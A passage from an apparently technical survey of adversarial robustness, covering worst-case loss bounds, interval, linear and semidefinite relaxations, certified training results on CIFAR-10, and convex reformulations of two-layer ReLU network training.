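With label +1, the loss is 1.2 and 0.8 at the two vertices, but 1.3 at the unaltered input and 1.5 at the peak, x = 0. FGSM moves to a vertex whenever no entry of the gradient is zero, so here it moves past the peak to −0.3 and lowers the loss from 1.3 to 1.2. PGD with small steps would stop close to 0 and reach a loss of almost 1.5.

With label −1, the rule holds and the worst input is the vertex at 0.7. The network has the same convex score for both labels. For label −1, the hinge loss rises with the score, so the loss is also convex. For label +1, the loss falls as the score rises, so the minimum of the score becomes a maximum of the loss.

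Evaluating a nonconvex loss at every vertex of the box is therefore an attack, and gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. Getting an upper bound from the vertices requires a convex function that lies on or above the loss throughout the box. The largest value of this function at the vertices is at least as high as the loss anywhere in the box.

For label +1, the loss in the example is 1.5 − |x|. Every line 1.5 − t·x with t between −1 and 1 lies on or above the loss. With t = 1, the line equals 1.8 and 0.8 at the two vertices, which gives an upper bound of 1.8. With t = 0, the line is flat at 1.5, and the bound is exact. All these bounds are valid, but how tight they are depends on which convex function is used.

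### A finite search can still be too long

For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the box has 2^784 vertices, or about 10^236, which is too many to check one by one. The linear case avoids this search because the features do not interact. When features interact, finding the worst vertex can be NP-hard, even for a convex function.

Max-Cut is one such problem. Given a network of nodes joined by edges, the task is to split the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. To write it as a maximisation over a box, give each node i a number δ_i between −1 and 1, and maximise

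¼ Σ (δ_i − δ_j)², summed over all edges between nodes i and j.

This is a convex quadratic function, so it reaches its maximum at a vertex, where every δ_i is −1 or +1, depending on its group. An edge within a group contributes 0, and an edge between the groups contributes ¼ × 2² = 1. The maximum is therefore the largest number of edges that any split can cut.

For a triangle, the function is ¼[(δ_1 − δ_2)² + (δ_2 − δ_3)² + (δ_1 − δ_3)²]. At (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) it is 0, because all the nodes are in one group. Each of the other six vertices separates one node from the other two, which cuts two edges and gives the maximum value, 2. Eight vertices are easy to check by hand, but a polynomial-time method for every problem of this kind would also solve Max-Cut in polynomial time.

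The time needed to find the worst vertex depends more on the number of ways the features interact than on the number of features. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of choosing some of n vectors in r dimensions so that their sum is as long as possible. The squared length is a convex quadratic function of n weights between 0 and 1, so by the vertex rule we need only consider weights of exactly 0 or 1. The best exact methods take about n^(r−1) steps, times a polynomial factor, instead of 2^n. With r = 3, that is practical even for hundreds of vectors. Das and colleagues proved that no method can be substantially faster in general if the exponential time hypothesis holds. Two other research groups and an automated AI system independently proved closely related hardness results, which makes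 a mistake in the basic conclusion less likely.

Classifiers with quadratic scores have the same problem. In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) expressed the search for the worst perturbation as maximising a polynomial over the box. They let an algorithm search a larger box, of radius γε, provided it finds a perturbation at least as harmful as the worst one in the original box. For linear scores, γ = 1 is possible. For quadratic scores with n features, their polynomial-time method for learning a robust classifier has γ of order √(log n). They also proved that, under standard assumptions, any efficient method needs γ > 1. For 784 features, √(log n) is about 2.6, but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

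### Replacing the box with an l1 ball

An l1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to a radius ρ. It has only 2d vertices in d dimensions, because at each vertex a single feature has changed by +ρ or −ρ and the others are unchanged. In two dimensions it is a diamond with four corners. In 784 dimensions it has 1,568 vertices, so a computer can easily evaluate a convex function at all of them.

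An l1 ball approximates a box poorly. At a vertex of the box, all d features have moved by ε, so the absolute changes add up to dε. An l1 ball must therefore have radius at least dε to contain the box. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that radius is 78.4. The ball then includes inputs in which one pixel has changed by 78.4, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

In the linear example, the l1 ball that contains the box has radius 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The largest absolute weight is 1, so the margin could fall by 0.6 over this ball, to 0.4. The true worst margin over the box is 0.65. The two margins are equal only when all the weights have the same absolute value, and the gap is widest when one weight is much larger in absolute value than the rest.

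### A provable bound from 2d points

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, trained networks on an upper bound, called RUB, that relies on the l1 ball having few vertices. They derived it with convex conjugates, a tool from robust optimisation, but the vertex rule gives the same formula in fewer steps. For a two-layer network with two classes, the goal is to bound the negative margin −y·f(x + δ), which is a sum of terms a_j max(0, z_j). Here z_j is the input to neuron j after the perturbation, and a_j = −y·α_j.

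1. Keep every term with a positive a_j, because it is already convex in the perturbation.
2. Replace every term with a negative a_j by a_j·t_j·z_j, where t_j is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Since t_j·z_j never exceeds max(0, z_j) and a_j is negative, the new term is never below the old one. It is also linear, and so convex.
3. Evaluate the resulting convex function at the 2d vertices of the l1 ball and take the largest value.
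4. Compute the loss at the margin that corresponds to this value.

Any choice of t_j between 0 and 1 gives an upper bound. Bertsimas and colleagues set t_j to 1 if neuron j is on at the unaltered input and to 0 if it is off, which avoids a search for the best values but can loosen the bound. With one feature, the l1 ball and the box are the same interval, so the method applies directly to f(x) = |x| − 0.5 with label +1. At the unaltered input x = 0.2, the neuron max(0, x) is on and max(0, −x) is off, so the negative margin 0.5 − |x| becomes 0.5 − x. Its largest value is 0.8, at x = −0.3, so the bound on the hinge loss is 1.8. Setting both t_j to 0 gives the exact value, 1.5.

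Deeper networks need the same replacement at every layer. With more than two classes, the method separately bounds how far the score of each wrong class can rise above that of the right class. This adds some slack, because the perturbation that most favours one wrong class may do little for another. The method uses the l1 ball because step 3 would require a search over 2^d vertices with the box.

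Bertsimas and colleagues also proposed aRUB, a method that needs less computation and does work with the box. It treats each score as linear near the input and applies the closed form for linear scores, with the gradient in place of w. For two classes, the estimated worst margin is y·f(x) − ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. This does not give a true upper bound on the loss, because the network may be nonlinear within the box. In the two-peaked example of the previous section, with label −1, x = 0 and ε = 1, the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate of the largest score is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The resulting hinge loss is 1.5, while the true maximum is 2.7. RUB gives exactly 2.7, provided that the term x comes from a neuron that stays on throughout the box.

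Bertsimas and colleagues tested how often the estimate fails by comparing aRUB with the loss found by PGD on many networks trained on tabular data. aRUB was higher in 99% of cases at ε = 0.01, 86% at ε = 0.3 and 79% at ε = 1. Since PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss, aRUB may have fallen below the true maximum more often than it fell below the PGD loss.

### What the bound achieved in experiments

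Bertsimas and colleagues trained more than 40,000 networks on 46 tabular data sets and three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). In the main experiments, each network had three hidden layers of 200 neurons. They used RUB to compute the share of test images that were provably safe within an l1 ball. The table compares four training methods. The last column gives ρ/d, the radius of the largest box inside the ball.

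| Images and l1 radius ρ | RUB | aRUB (l1 version) | PGD training | Ordinary training | Box radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.8 | 97.11% | 96.48% | 95.55% | 93.87% | 0.0036 |
| MNIST, 28 | 74.96% | 26.05% | 11.60% | 10.23% | 0.036 |
| Fashion MNIST, 2.8 | 86.02% | 85.59% | 78.75% | 77.50% | 0.0036 |
| Fashion MNIST, 28 | 66.95% | 47.54% | 15.55% | 9.88% | 0.036 |
| CIFAR, 5.54 | 45.66% | 43.36% | 37.42% | 37.19% | 0.0018 |
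| CIFAR, 27.71 | 32.85% | 27.19% | 14.02% | 8.95% to 14.88% | 0.0090 |

The range in the last row covers the neighbouring radii of 16.63 and 55.43. At 27.71 itself, ordinary training reached 9.02%.

RUB has a clear lead at large radii but not at small ones. With ρ = 0.28 on MNIST, RUB scores 97.46% and PGD training scores 98.36%. The comparison also favours RUB, because every network is judged by the bound that only RUB minimised. Against actual l1 attacks of size 28 on MNIST, PGD-trained networks kept 93.87% accuracy and RUB-trained networks 91.84%. Training on the bound therefore made it much easier to prove networks safe, but there is little sign that it made them more resistant to attacks at this radius.

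The results give only weak guarantees for the box. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a box radius of 0.0036 is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent. On MNIST, RUB training kept 68.52% accuracy against attacks within the box at ε = 0.3, compared with 93.16% for PGD training and 89.96% for the box version of aRUB.

Bertsimas and colleagues also reported that RUB resisted attacks best when the perturbations were very large, but this result is doubtful. On Fashion MNIST with a box radius of 5, RUB kept 37.77% accuracy and PGD training kept 18.52%. Even if standardising stretched the pixel range to about 3, a box that large around any image contains the same uniform grey image. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, its accuracy under the worst perturbations cannot exceed about 10%. The attacks must have missed many harmful perturbations,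 and RUB's higher figure may only mean that they missed more of them on its networks.

RUB needs more computation as the number of features, d, grows, because each training point requires 2d evaluations. On the tabular data, RUB processed 65 batches per second and PGD training processed 4.5. On the images, RUB processed only 4.8 batches per second, compared with 3.7 for PGD training and 473 for ordinary training.

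### Networks that are convex in their input

Another approach is to restrict the network so that its score is always convex. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) introduced networks of this kind. A two-layer ReLU network has a convex score if every output weight α_j is nonnegative. In a deeper network, all weights after the first layer must be nonnegative, although direct connections from the input to later layers can have either sign. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) explains layer by layer why the score is convex. A nonnegative weighted sum of convex functions is convex, and it stays convex after passing through a convex function that never decreases, such as the ReLU.

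The vertex rule then applies to training points labelled −1, for which the attacker wants the highest score. Finding the right vertex can still be intractable. For example, the function ½ Σ |δ_i − δ_j|, summed over the edges of a graph, is an input-convex network with two neurons per edge. Its maximum over the box −1 ≤ δ_i ≤ 1 is again the Max-Cut value. For a triangle, the network has six neurons and the maximum is 2.

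For points labelled +1, the attacker wants the lowest score, and the perturbation that gives it may lie in the interior of the box, as it does for |x| − 0.5 when 0 is inside the box. This perturbation is easy to find because every local minimum of a convex function over a box is a global minimum. For an input-convex ReLU network, the search can be written as a linear program. For points labelled −1, the attacker wants the highest score, which can be hard to find even though it is always reached at a vertex.

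Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, built classifiers around the easy case. They considered tasks in which attackers want to cause only one kind of mistake. A spammer, for example, wants the filter to pass spam as ordinary mail and has no reason to do the reverse. If spam has label +1 and the score f is convex, f never falls below its tangent plane at x, so

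f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ ≥ f(x) − ε‖∇f(x)‖₁.

The message therefore stays classified as spam throughout the box if ε is less than f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₁. For f(x) = |x| − 0.5 and x = 0.8, the score is 0.3 and the slope is 1, so the safe radius is 0.3. This radius is exact because the score reaches zero at x = 0.5. The formula resembles aRUB, but here the bound is guaranteed because f is convex.

Each certificate needs only one evaluation of the network and one gradient. In the experiments of Pfrommer and colleagues, computing a certificate took less than 0.003 seconds per input, while α,β-CROWN took 6 to 9 seconds to check a single radius. The certified radii were as good as or better than those of competing methods for l1 perturbations, but only comparable for the box. The box formula divides by the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which tends to grow with the number of pixels, whereas the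 l1 formula divides only by the largest absolute entry.

The restriction also limits what the classifier can represent. The inputs with a score of 0 or less form a convex set, so any weighted average of two inputs classified as −1 must also be classified as −1. This limit may matter less in high dimensions. Pfrommer and colleagues found that no cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set is a weighted average of the dog images, or the reverse, so some input-convex network classifies all of these images correctly. However, the network they trained reached only 73.4% accuracy on them. To improve on this, they gave the network an extra input for each pixel, equal to the absolute distance of its value from the average. The score is then no longer convex in the original pixels, but a certificate still follows because the added inputs cannot change faster than the pixels.

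## How can the worst case be bounded for a fixed network?

Finding the exact worst loss of an ordinary ReLU network can take exponential time, but an upper bound is much faster to compute. The usual technique is relaxation, which gives the attacker extra freedom until the maximum becomes easy to compute. The attacker can still make every real perturbation, so the relaxed maximum is never below the true one.

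The best-known relaxations use intervals, linear programs and semidefinite programs. All three bound only the inner maximisation, with the weights fixed.

We only need to bound the highest score f in the perturbation box, which the attacker seeks for a point labelled −1. For a point labelled +1, the same methods bound the highest value of −f. Both cases give a lower bound on the margin, and the hinge or cross-entropy loss at that bound is an upper bound on the worst loss.

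### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose that each input x_i to a layer lies within r_i of a centre c_i, and that a neuron computes z = Σ_i w_i x_i + b. Writing x_i = c_i + e_i, where |e_i| ≤ r_i, gives

z = (Σ_i w_i c_i + b) + Σ_i w_i e_i.

As with a linear score, each term is largest when e_i = r_i · sign(w_i), so z lies within Σ_i |w_i| r_i of its value at the centre.

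In the first layer, every radius r_i equals ε and the features vary independently, so the limits are exact. The ReLU is nondecreasing, so it turns limits l and h into max(0, l) and max(0, h). The midpoint and half-width of this new range become the centre and radius for the next layer. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice, once with the weights and once with their absolute values.

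The bound is loose because each neuron may use a different vertex. A first-layer neuron with weights w reaches its upper limit at the vertex ε · sign(w), and two neurons with different signs reach theirs at different vertices. Interval arithmetic combines these extremes even if no single input can produce them together. Take ε = 1 and the score

f(δ) = max(0, 2 + δ₁ + δ₂) − max(0, 2 + δ₁ − δ₂).

Each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 4, so the interval bound is 4 − 0 = 4. No single δ reaches this bound, because the first neuron outputs 4 only at δ = (1, 1) and the second outputs 0 only at δ = (−1, 1). Neither neuron switches off inside the box, so f(δ) = 2δ₂ there, and the true maximum is 2.

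The slack depends on how the network computes the function. The network max(0, 2 + 2δ₂) − 2 has the same score as f everywhere in the box, but its interval bound is exactly 2. Training can therefore tighten the bound by finding weights that do not rely on one neuron cancelling another. Without such training, the slack compounds from layer to layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) cites findings that it grows exponentially with depth.

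### Linear relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, keep track of how the neurons depend on a shared input. If a neuron's input z has limits l and h that are both positive, its output is z. If both are negative, the output is 0. If l is negative and h is positive, the graph of the ReLU bends at zero, and they replace it with a triangle that contains it:

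y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

The corners of the triangle are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (h, h). With l = −2 and h = 2, the top side is y = 1 + z/2, so the attacker can choose any output from 0 to 1 when the input is 0, even though the true output is 0.

All these conditions are linear, as are the rest of the network and the limits of the box, so maximising the score is a linear program. Solving one for every training point and every wrong class would still be too slow for training, so Wong and Kolter use its dual, a companion problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid bound on the original. They choose a permitted solution with a formula, so they don't need a linear-program solver. For a two-layer network, the calculation has four steps.

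1. Compute the limits l_j and h_j of each neuron's input with the interval rule.
2. Give each neuron a slope s_j, which is 1 if the neuron is always on, 0 if it is always off and h_j/(h_j − l_j) if it can switch.
3. Replace the neuron's output with s_j z_j. If the neuron can switch and its output weight α_j is positive, add −s_j l_j, which turns the line into the top side of the triangle. If α_j is negative, the line without this constant lies on or below the ReLU, so the replacement cannot lower the score.
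4. The result is a linear function of the perturbation. Its maximum is its value at the centre of the box plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

The coefficients are the entries of Σ_j α_j s_j u_j, where u_j is the weight vector of neuron j. The gradient of the score has the same formula, except that every slope is 0 or 1, so a slightly modified backward pass can compute the bound. In a deeper network, the same kind of pass also computes the limits for each layer from those of the layers before it.

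RUB, the bound of Bertsimas and colleagues, also substitutes lines for neurons that have negative weights, but it leaves the other neurons convex, so computing it requires checking vertices. Replacing every neuron with a line avoids this check and makes the box manageable.

In the example above, both neurons stay on, so the linear bound is exactly 2. It is looser for the score

g(δ) = max(0, δ₁ + δ₂) + max(0, δ₁ − δ₂).

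With ε = 1, both inputs range from −2 to 2, so both slopes are ½ and both added constants are 1. The sum of the lines is 2 + δ₁, which gives a bound of 3. The true maximum is 2, and the interval bound is 4.

Wong and Kolter trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST to minimize the bound, with ε = 0.1. The network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered test images, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most ε could raise its error above 5.82%. PGD raised the error to 4.11%. An ordinarily trained network had a lower error on unaltered images, 1.07%, but PGD raised it to 81.68%. Training on the bound took about five hours on one graphics card and required between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

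### Semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, studied networks with one hidden layer and bounded how steep the score can be. The score cannot rise faster than its steepest gradient in the box, so

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁,

where the maximum covers all inputs in the box. The gradient is Σ_j α_j s_j u_j, where s_j is 1 if neuron j is on and 0 if it is off. Some on/off combinations may occur nowhere in the box, but including them can only raise the bound. The l1 norm of a vector is its largest dot product with any vector t whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The bound therefore becomes

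f(x) + ε · max Σ_j α_j s_j (t·u_j), with 0 ≤ s_j ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ t_i ≤ 1.

This is a quadratic function over a box, and maximising it is similar to Max-Cut, so it is intractable in general. Goemans and Williamson found a convex relaxation of Max-Cut in 1995, which Raghunathan and colleagues adapted in three steps.

1. Write s_j = (1 + σ_j)/2, so that every variable lies between −1 and 1. If the constant 1 counts as a variable too, every term is now a product of two variables.
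2. Replace each variable with a vector of length at most 1, and each product with a dot product. Numbers are the special case in which all the vectors lie along one line, so the maximum cannot fall.
3. Collect the dot products in a matrix P. The possible matrices are exactly those that are positive semidefinite, meaning that v·(Pv) ≥ 0 for every vector v, and have no diagonal entry above 1. They form a convex set, and the objective is linear in P.

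Such a problem is a semidefinite program, and standard software can solve it. For the score g above, the quantity to maximise is

½[2t₁ + σ₁(t₁ + t₂) + σ₂(t₁ − t₂)],

which is at most 2 when the variables are numbers. When they are vectors, t₁ and t₂ can be at right angles. Then t₁ + t₂ and t₁ − t₂ both have length √2, and the maximum rises to 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

| Highest score for ε = 1 | max(0, 2+δ₁+δ₂) − max(0, 2+δ₁−δ₂) | max(0, δ₁+δ₂) + max(0, δ₁−δ₂) |
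|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 2 |
| Interval bound | 4 | 4 |
| Linear bound | 2 | 3 |
| Semidefinite bound | 2.41 | 2.41 |

Neither the linear nor the semidefinite bound is always tighter. The semidefinite bound is looser in the first column because it allows both neurons to be inactive, although neither is inactive for any input in the box.

The semidefinite program does not involve the input x, so one solution serves every image. With ten classes there is one program for each of the 45 pairs of classes, and solving them all took about eight hours for a network with 500 hidden neurons. That is too slow to repeat during training, so Raghunathan and colleagues also turned to the dual. If M is the matrix of coefficients in the quadratic and D is its number of rows, then for any list of numbers c,

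f(x) + (ε/4)[D · λ(c) + Σ_i max(0, c_i)]

is a valid bound, where λ(c) is the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c), or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. Gradient descent can adjust c together with the weights, and the bound holds at every step.

The resulting network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered MNIST digits, with a proof that no attack at ε = 0.1 could raise its error above 35%. Wong and Kolter then provided a network of the same shape, trained on their linear bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues evaluated both networks with both bounds.

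| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound on error | Linear bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound was almost useless on the network trained with the other bound, although PGD fooled both networks fairly rarely. The semidefinite bound was also far above the PGD error on an adversarially trained network. A bound's tightness thus depends heavily on whether training has adapted the network to it.

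### Training on a bound is still nonconvex

To train on any of these bounds, the learner lowers it by gradient descent on the weights. A low final value gives the guarantee described in the first section, but the problem is still nonconvex in the weights, so much better weights may exist.

The one-neuron example from the first section shows this. For ε up to 1, all three relaxations are exact at the three pairs of weights compared there, so the bound, like the robust loss, is higher at the midpoint than at either end. Relaxing the attacker's problem does not change the product of u and α. Removing that source of nonconvexity requires describing the network differently, as the convex program of Bai and colleagues does.

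### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with a looser bound often works better than training with a tighter one, even though the tighter bound overstates the worst-case loss by less. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that interval training often outperforms training with DeepZ and CROWN, two linear relaxations that prove more images safe when applied to an ordinarily trained network.

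One explanation is that tighter bounds are harder for gradient descent to minimise. When a neuron's input range (l, h) contains zero, CROWN bounds its output from below with a line whose slope is 1 if h exceeds −l and 0 otherwise. If a small change in the weights moves the range from (−1, 0.99) to (−1, 1.01), the value of that line at −1 jumps from 0 to −1. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

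Jumps cannot be the whole explanation, because the slope h/(h − l) in Wong and Kolter's method changes smoothly as long as the neuron can switch on or off. Mao and colleagues also list sensitivity, meaning that small changes in the weights can greatly change a tight bound. Balauca and colleagues have tried to remove these obstacles by smoothing the loss, which should help if optimisation is the problem, but Mao and colleagues still found that intervals worked best for training.

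The other explanation is that interval training changes the network until the interval bound is no longer loose, as in the rewritten example above. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work in which interval training tightened a network's interval bounds and other methods did not. If so, the slack on an ordinary network is a poor guide to the slack after interval training. However, the network must give up useful computations whose interval bounds are loose, so it classifies unaltered images less well.

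The two explanations are compatible. The paradox also has exceptions. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the output, does better than pure interval training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 but worse at 8/255.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Certified training is any training method designed to make the trained network's robustness easy to prove. Early methods minimised a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. The leading methods now combine the interval bound with an attack, which constrains the network less.

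- SABR uses PGD to find a harmful input, then computes interval bounds over a small box around it instead of the full perturbation box.
- STAPS starts from a small box in the same way, but uses intervals only for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP minimises (1 − τ) times the loss found by PGD plus τ times the interval bound. If PGD finds a loss of 0.5, the interval bound is 8 and τ = 0.01, the mixture is 0.575.
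- CC-Dist also mixes attacks with intervals, and in addition pulls the network's internal features towards those of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduced it.
- AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, trains the network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as a teacher gives on unaltered ones, and adds the interval bound.

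These mixed losses are not upper bounds on the robust loss, so a low training loss no longer proves robustness. An exact verifier has to prove it after training, typically with a limit of 600 or 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy counts only the images that the verifier proves safe within that limit.

Comparisons used to be unreliable because each group tuned its own method more carefully than its rivals'. Mao and colleagues therefore reimplemented the main methods in one library, CTBENCH, and tuned them systematically. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran a wider automated search for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. The "retuned" rows below show the settings with the highest certified accuracy among those they tabulated. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10.

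| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 88.67 | about 0 | 78.71 | about 0 | Mao and colleagues |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 | Mao and colleagues |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 | Mao and colleagues |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33 | 60.94 | 52.47 | 34.41 | Kaulen and colleagues |
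| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 | Mao and colleagues |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 | 64.44 | 54.93 | 34.96 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 | Mao and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 | Mao and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 | De Palma |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 | Melis and colleagues |

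The zeros for PGD training are estimates, because Mao and colleagues stopped after the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The networks may well be robust on many of these images, since at 2/255 the PGD-trained network kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack.

At 2/255, mixing in attacks has clearly helped, raising certified accuracy by about nine points and clean accuracy by more than ten over pure interval training. The ranking among the newest methods is much less certain, because a gap of half a point between two methods could easily come from tuning. A different setting of SABR from the same search reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, close to CC-Dist, even though SABR uses no teacher. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with their own teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, its certified accuracy fell to 59.80%.

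Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved. AD-CERT leads retuned IBP by 0.49 points, while the 95% confidence interval around De Palma's six-run average for CC-Dist is ±0.50 points. Clean accuracy has improved by a few points. Kaulen and colleagues also concluded that performance at larger radii has stalled.

Nearly all these networks share a seven-layer convolutional design with ReLUs. SortNet uses a different architecture, whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does. Melis and colleagues quote its accuracy at 8/255 as 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was 56.94%, much lower than the leaders'. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

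The published numbers are probably a little too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, which they describe as common practice in the field. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, every method's trade-off between clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 got worse.

Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the networks themselves, because verifiers can now certify nearly every image that these networks classify correctly under attack. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than one point above its certified accuracy. Its adversarially trained teacher, which had the same architecture, reached 73.55% on unaltered images and 41.99% under AutoAttack. Making the network provable therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 points on unaltered images and 5 points under attack. Larger networks trained with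 extra data reach about 71% under AutoAttack at this radius, twice the best certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in the table.

The weight of the interval term controls this trade-off. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As they lowered it, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the weight was too small to keep the network's robustness provable.

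### Which functions can a relaxation analyse exactly?

The accuracy gap could come from a failure of training or from a limit on what relaxations can analyse. As f and its rewritten version show, many networks can compute the same function, some with loose bounds and some with exact ones. The theoretical question is whether every function that a ReLU network can compute has at least one network with exact bounds.

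The common convex relaxations cannot give exact bounds for some functions, whichever ReLU network encodes them. An earlier result showed this for interval bounds and some convex piecewise-linear functions of a single feature. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that tighter relaxations can bound a larger class of one-feature functions exactly, and can do so for exponentially more networks encoding the same function. It also proves that even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately cannot, in general, give exact bounds for convex, monotone piecewise-linear functions of several features.

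The function max(x₁, x₂) is convex and monotone. For inputs between 0 and 1, its maximum is 1, and one network that computes it is max(0, x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Interval bounds limit each neuron separately to 1, so they bound the output by 2. The linear relaxation replaces the second neuron with its upper bound, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The total is then (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5.

Constraining several neurons together can tighten the bound. In the score g above, the two outputs can never add up to more than 2, and adding this condition to the linear program makes the bound exact. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete, meaning that their bounds stay loose for some networks whatever resources they use. The same paper shows two ways to avoid this limitation. One is to rewrite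 the network as an equivalent one, and the other is to split the input region into convex pieces and bound each piece separately.

These theorems limit exact analysis, but certification does not require exact analysis. A bound certifies an image if it shows that the margin stays positive, and a loose bound can do that when the margin is large. The theorems therefore make a fundamental limit plausible but do not show that it causes the gap on CIFAR-10.

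## How can training a two-layer ReLU network be written as a convex problem?

Relaxing the attacker's problem leaves the search for the weights nonconvex. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, removed that nonconvexity for training without an attacker, which is the min-max problem with ε = 0. They found a convex program with the same optimal value as the training problem

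minimise L(f) + (β/2) Σ_j (‖u_j‖² + α_j²).

Here f is the vector of scores the network gives the n training points, and L(f) is the average loss. The result holds for any loss that is convex in the scores, such as the hinge, squared and cross-entropy losses.

The training problem is nonconvex because the ReLU is nonlinear and because the network multiplies u_j by α_j. Pilanci and Ergen handle the nonlinearity by listing every set of training examples on which a neuron can be active. They handle the multiplication by combining u_j and α_j into one vector.

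### Activation patterns

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, so that Xu lists the n numbers x_k·u. A neuron with weights u is on for some training points and off for the others. Its activation pattern is the diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each point where x_k·u ≥ 0 and a 0 for each of the others. Multiplying by D sets the entries of the "off" points to zero, so

max(0, Xu) = DXu.

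For example, if Xu = (2, −1, 3), then D has the diagonal (1, 0, 1) and DXu = (2, 0, 3).

If D is fixed, the neuron's output on the training data is linear in u. The weights must then stay in the region where D is the right pattern, which means that x_k·u is at least 0 for the "on" points and at most 0 for the "off" points. In matrix form, with I the identity matrix, this is

(2D − I)Xu ≥ 0,

because 2D − I has +1 on its diagonal for each "on" point and −1 for each "off" point. These are n linear inequalities. The weights that satisfy them form a convex cone, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members and every positive multiple of each.

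There are infinitely many weight vectors but only finitely many patterns, D_1, …, D_P.

### The convex program

If a neuron has a positive output weight α, let v = αu. Multiplying u by a positive number does not change which points switch the neuron on, so the neuron adds αDXu = DXv to the scores. If α is negative, let w = |α|u, and the neuron adds −DXw. The convex program has one vector of each kind for every pattern:

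minimise L(Σ_i D_i X(v_i − w_i)) + β Σ_i (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)

subject to (2D_i − I)Xv_i ≥ 0 and (2D_i − I)Xw_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, P.

The matrices D_i and X are known, so the scores are linear in the unknowns. A convex loss applied to these scores is convex in the unknowns, the norms are convex, and the constraints are linear inequalities, so any local minimum is global.

Each pattern needs separate vectors for neurons with α = 1 and α = −1, because the constraints for D prevent one vector from representing both. A neuron with α = −1 contributes −DXu, which equals DX(−u), but −u violates the constraints because it switches on the points that u switches off.

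The squared penalty becomes a sum of norms through rescaling. Dividing u by a positive number and multiplying α by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged but can lower the penalty. A neuron with ‖u‖ = 4 and α = 1 has a penalty of (β/2)(16 + 1) = 8.5β. Halving u and doubling α reduces it to (β/2)(4 + 4) = 4β, which is the minimum. In general,

½(‖u‖² + α²) ≥ |α|·‖u‖,

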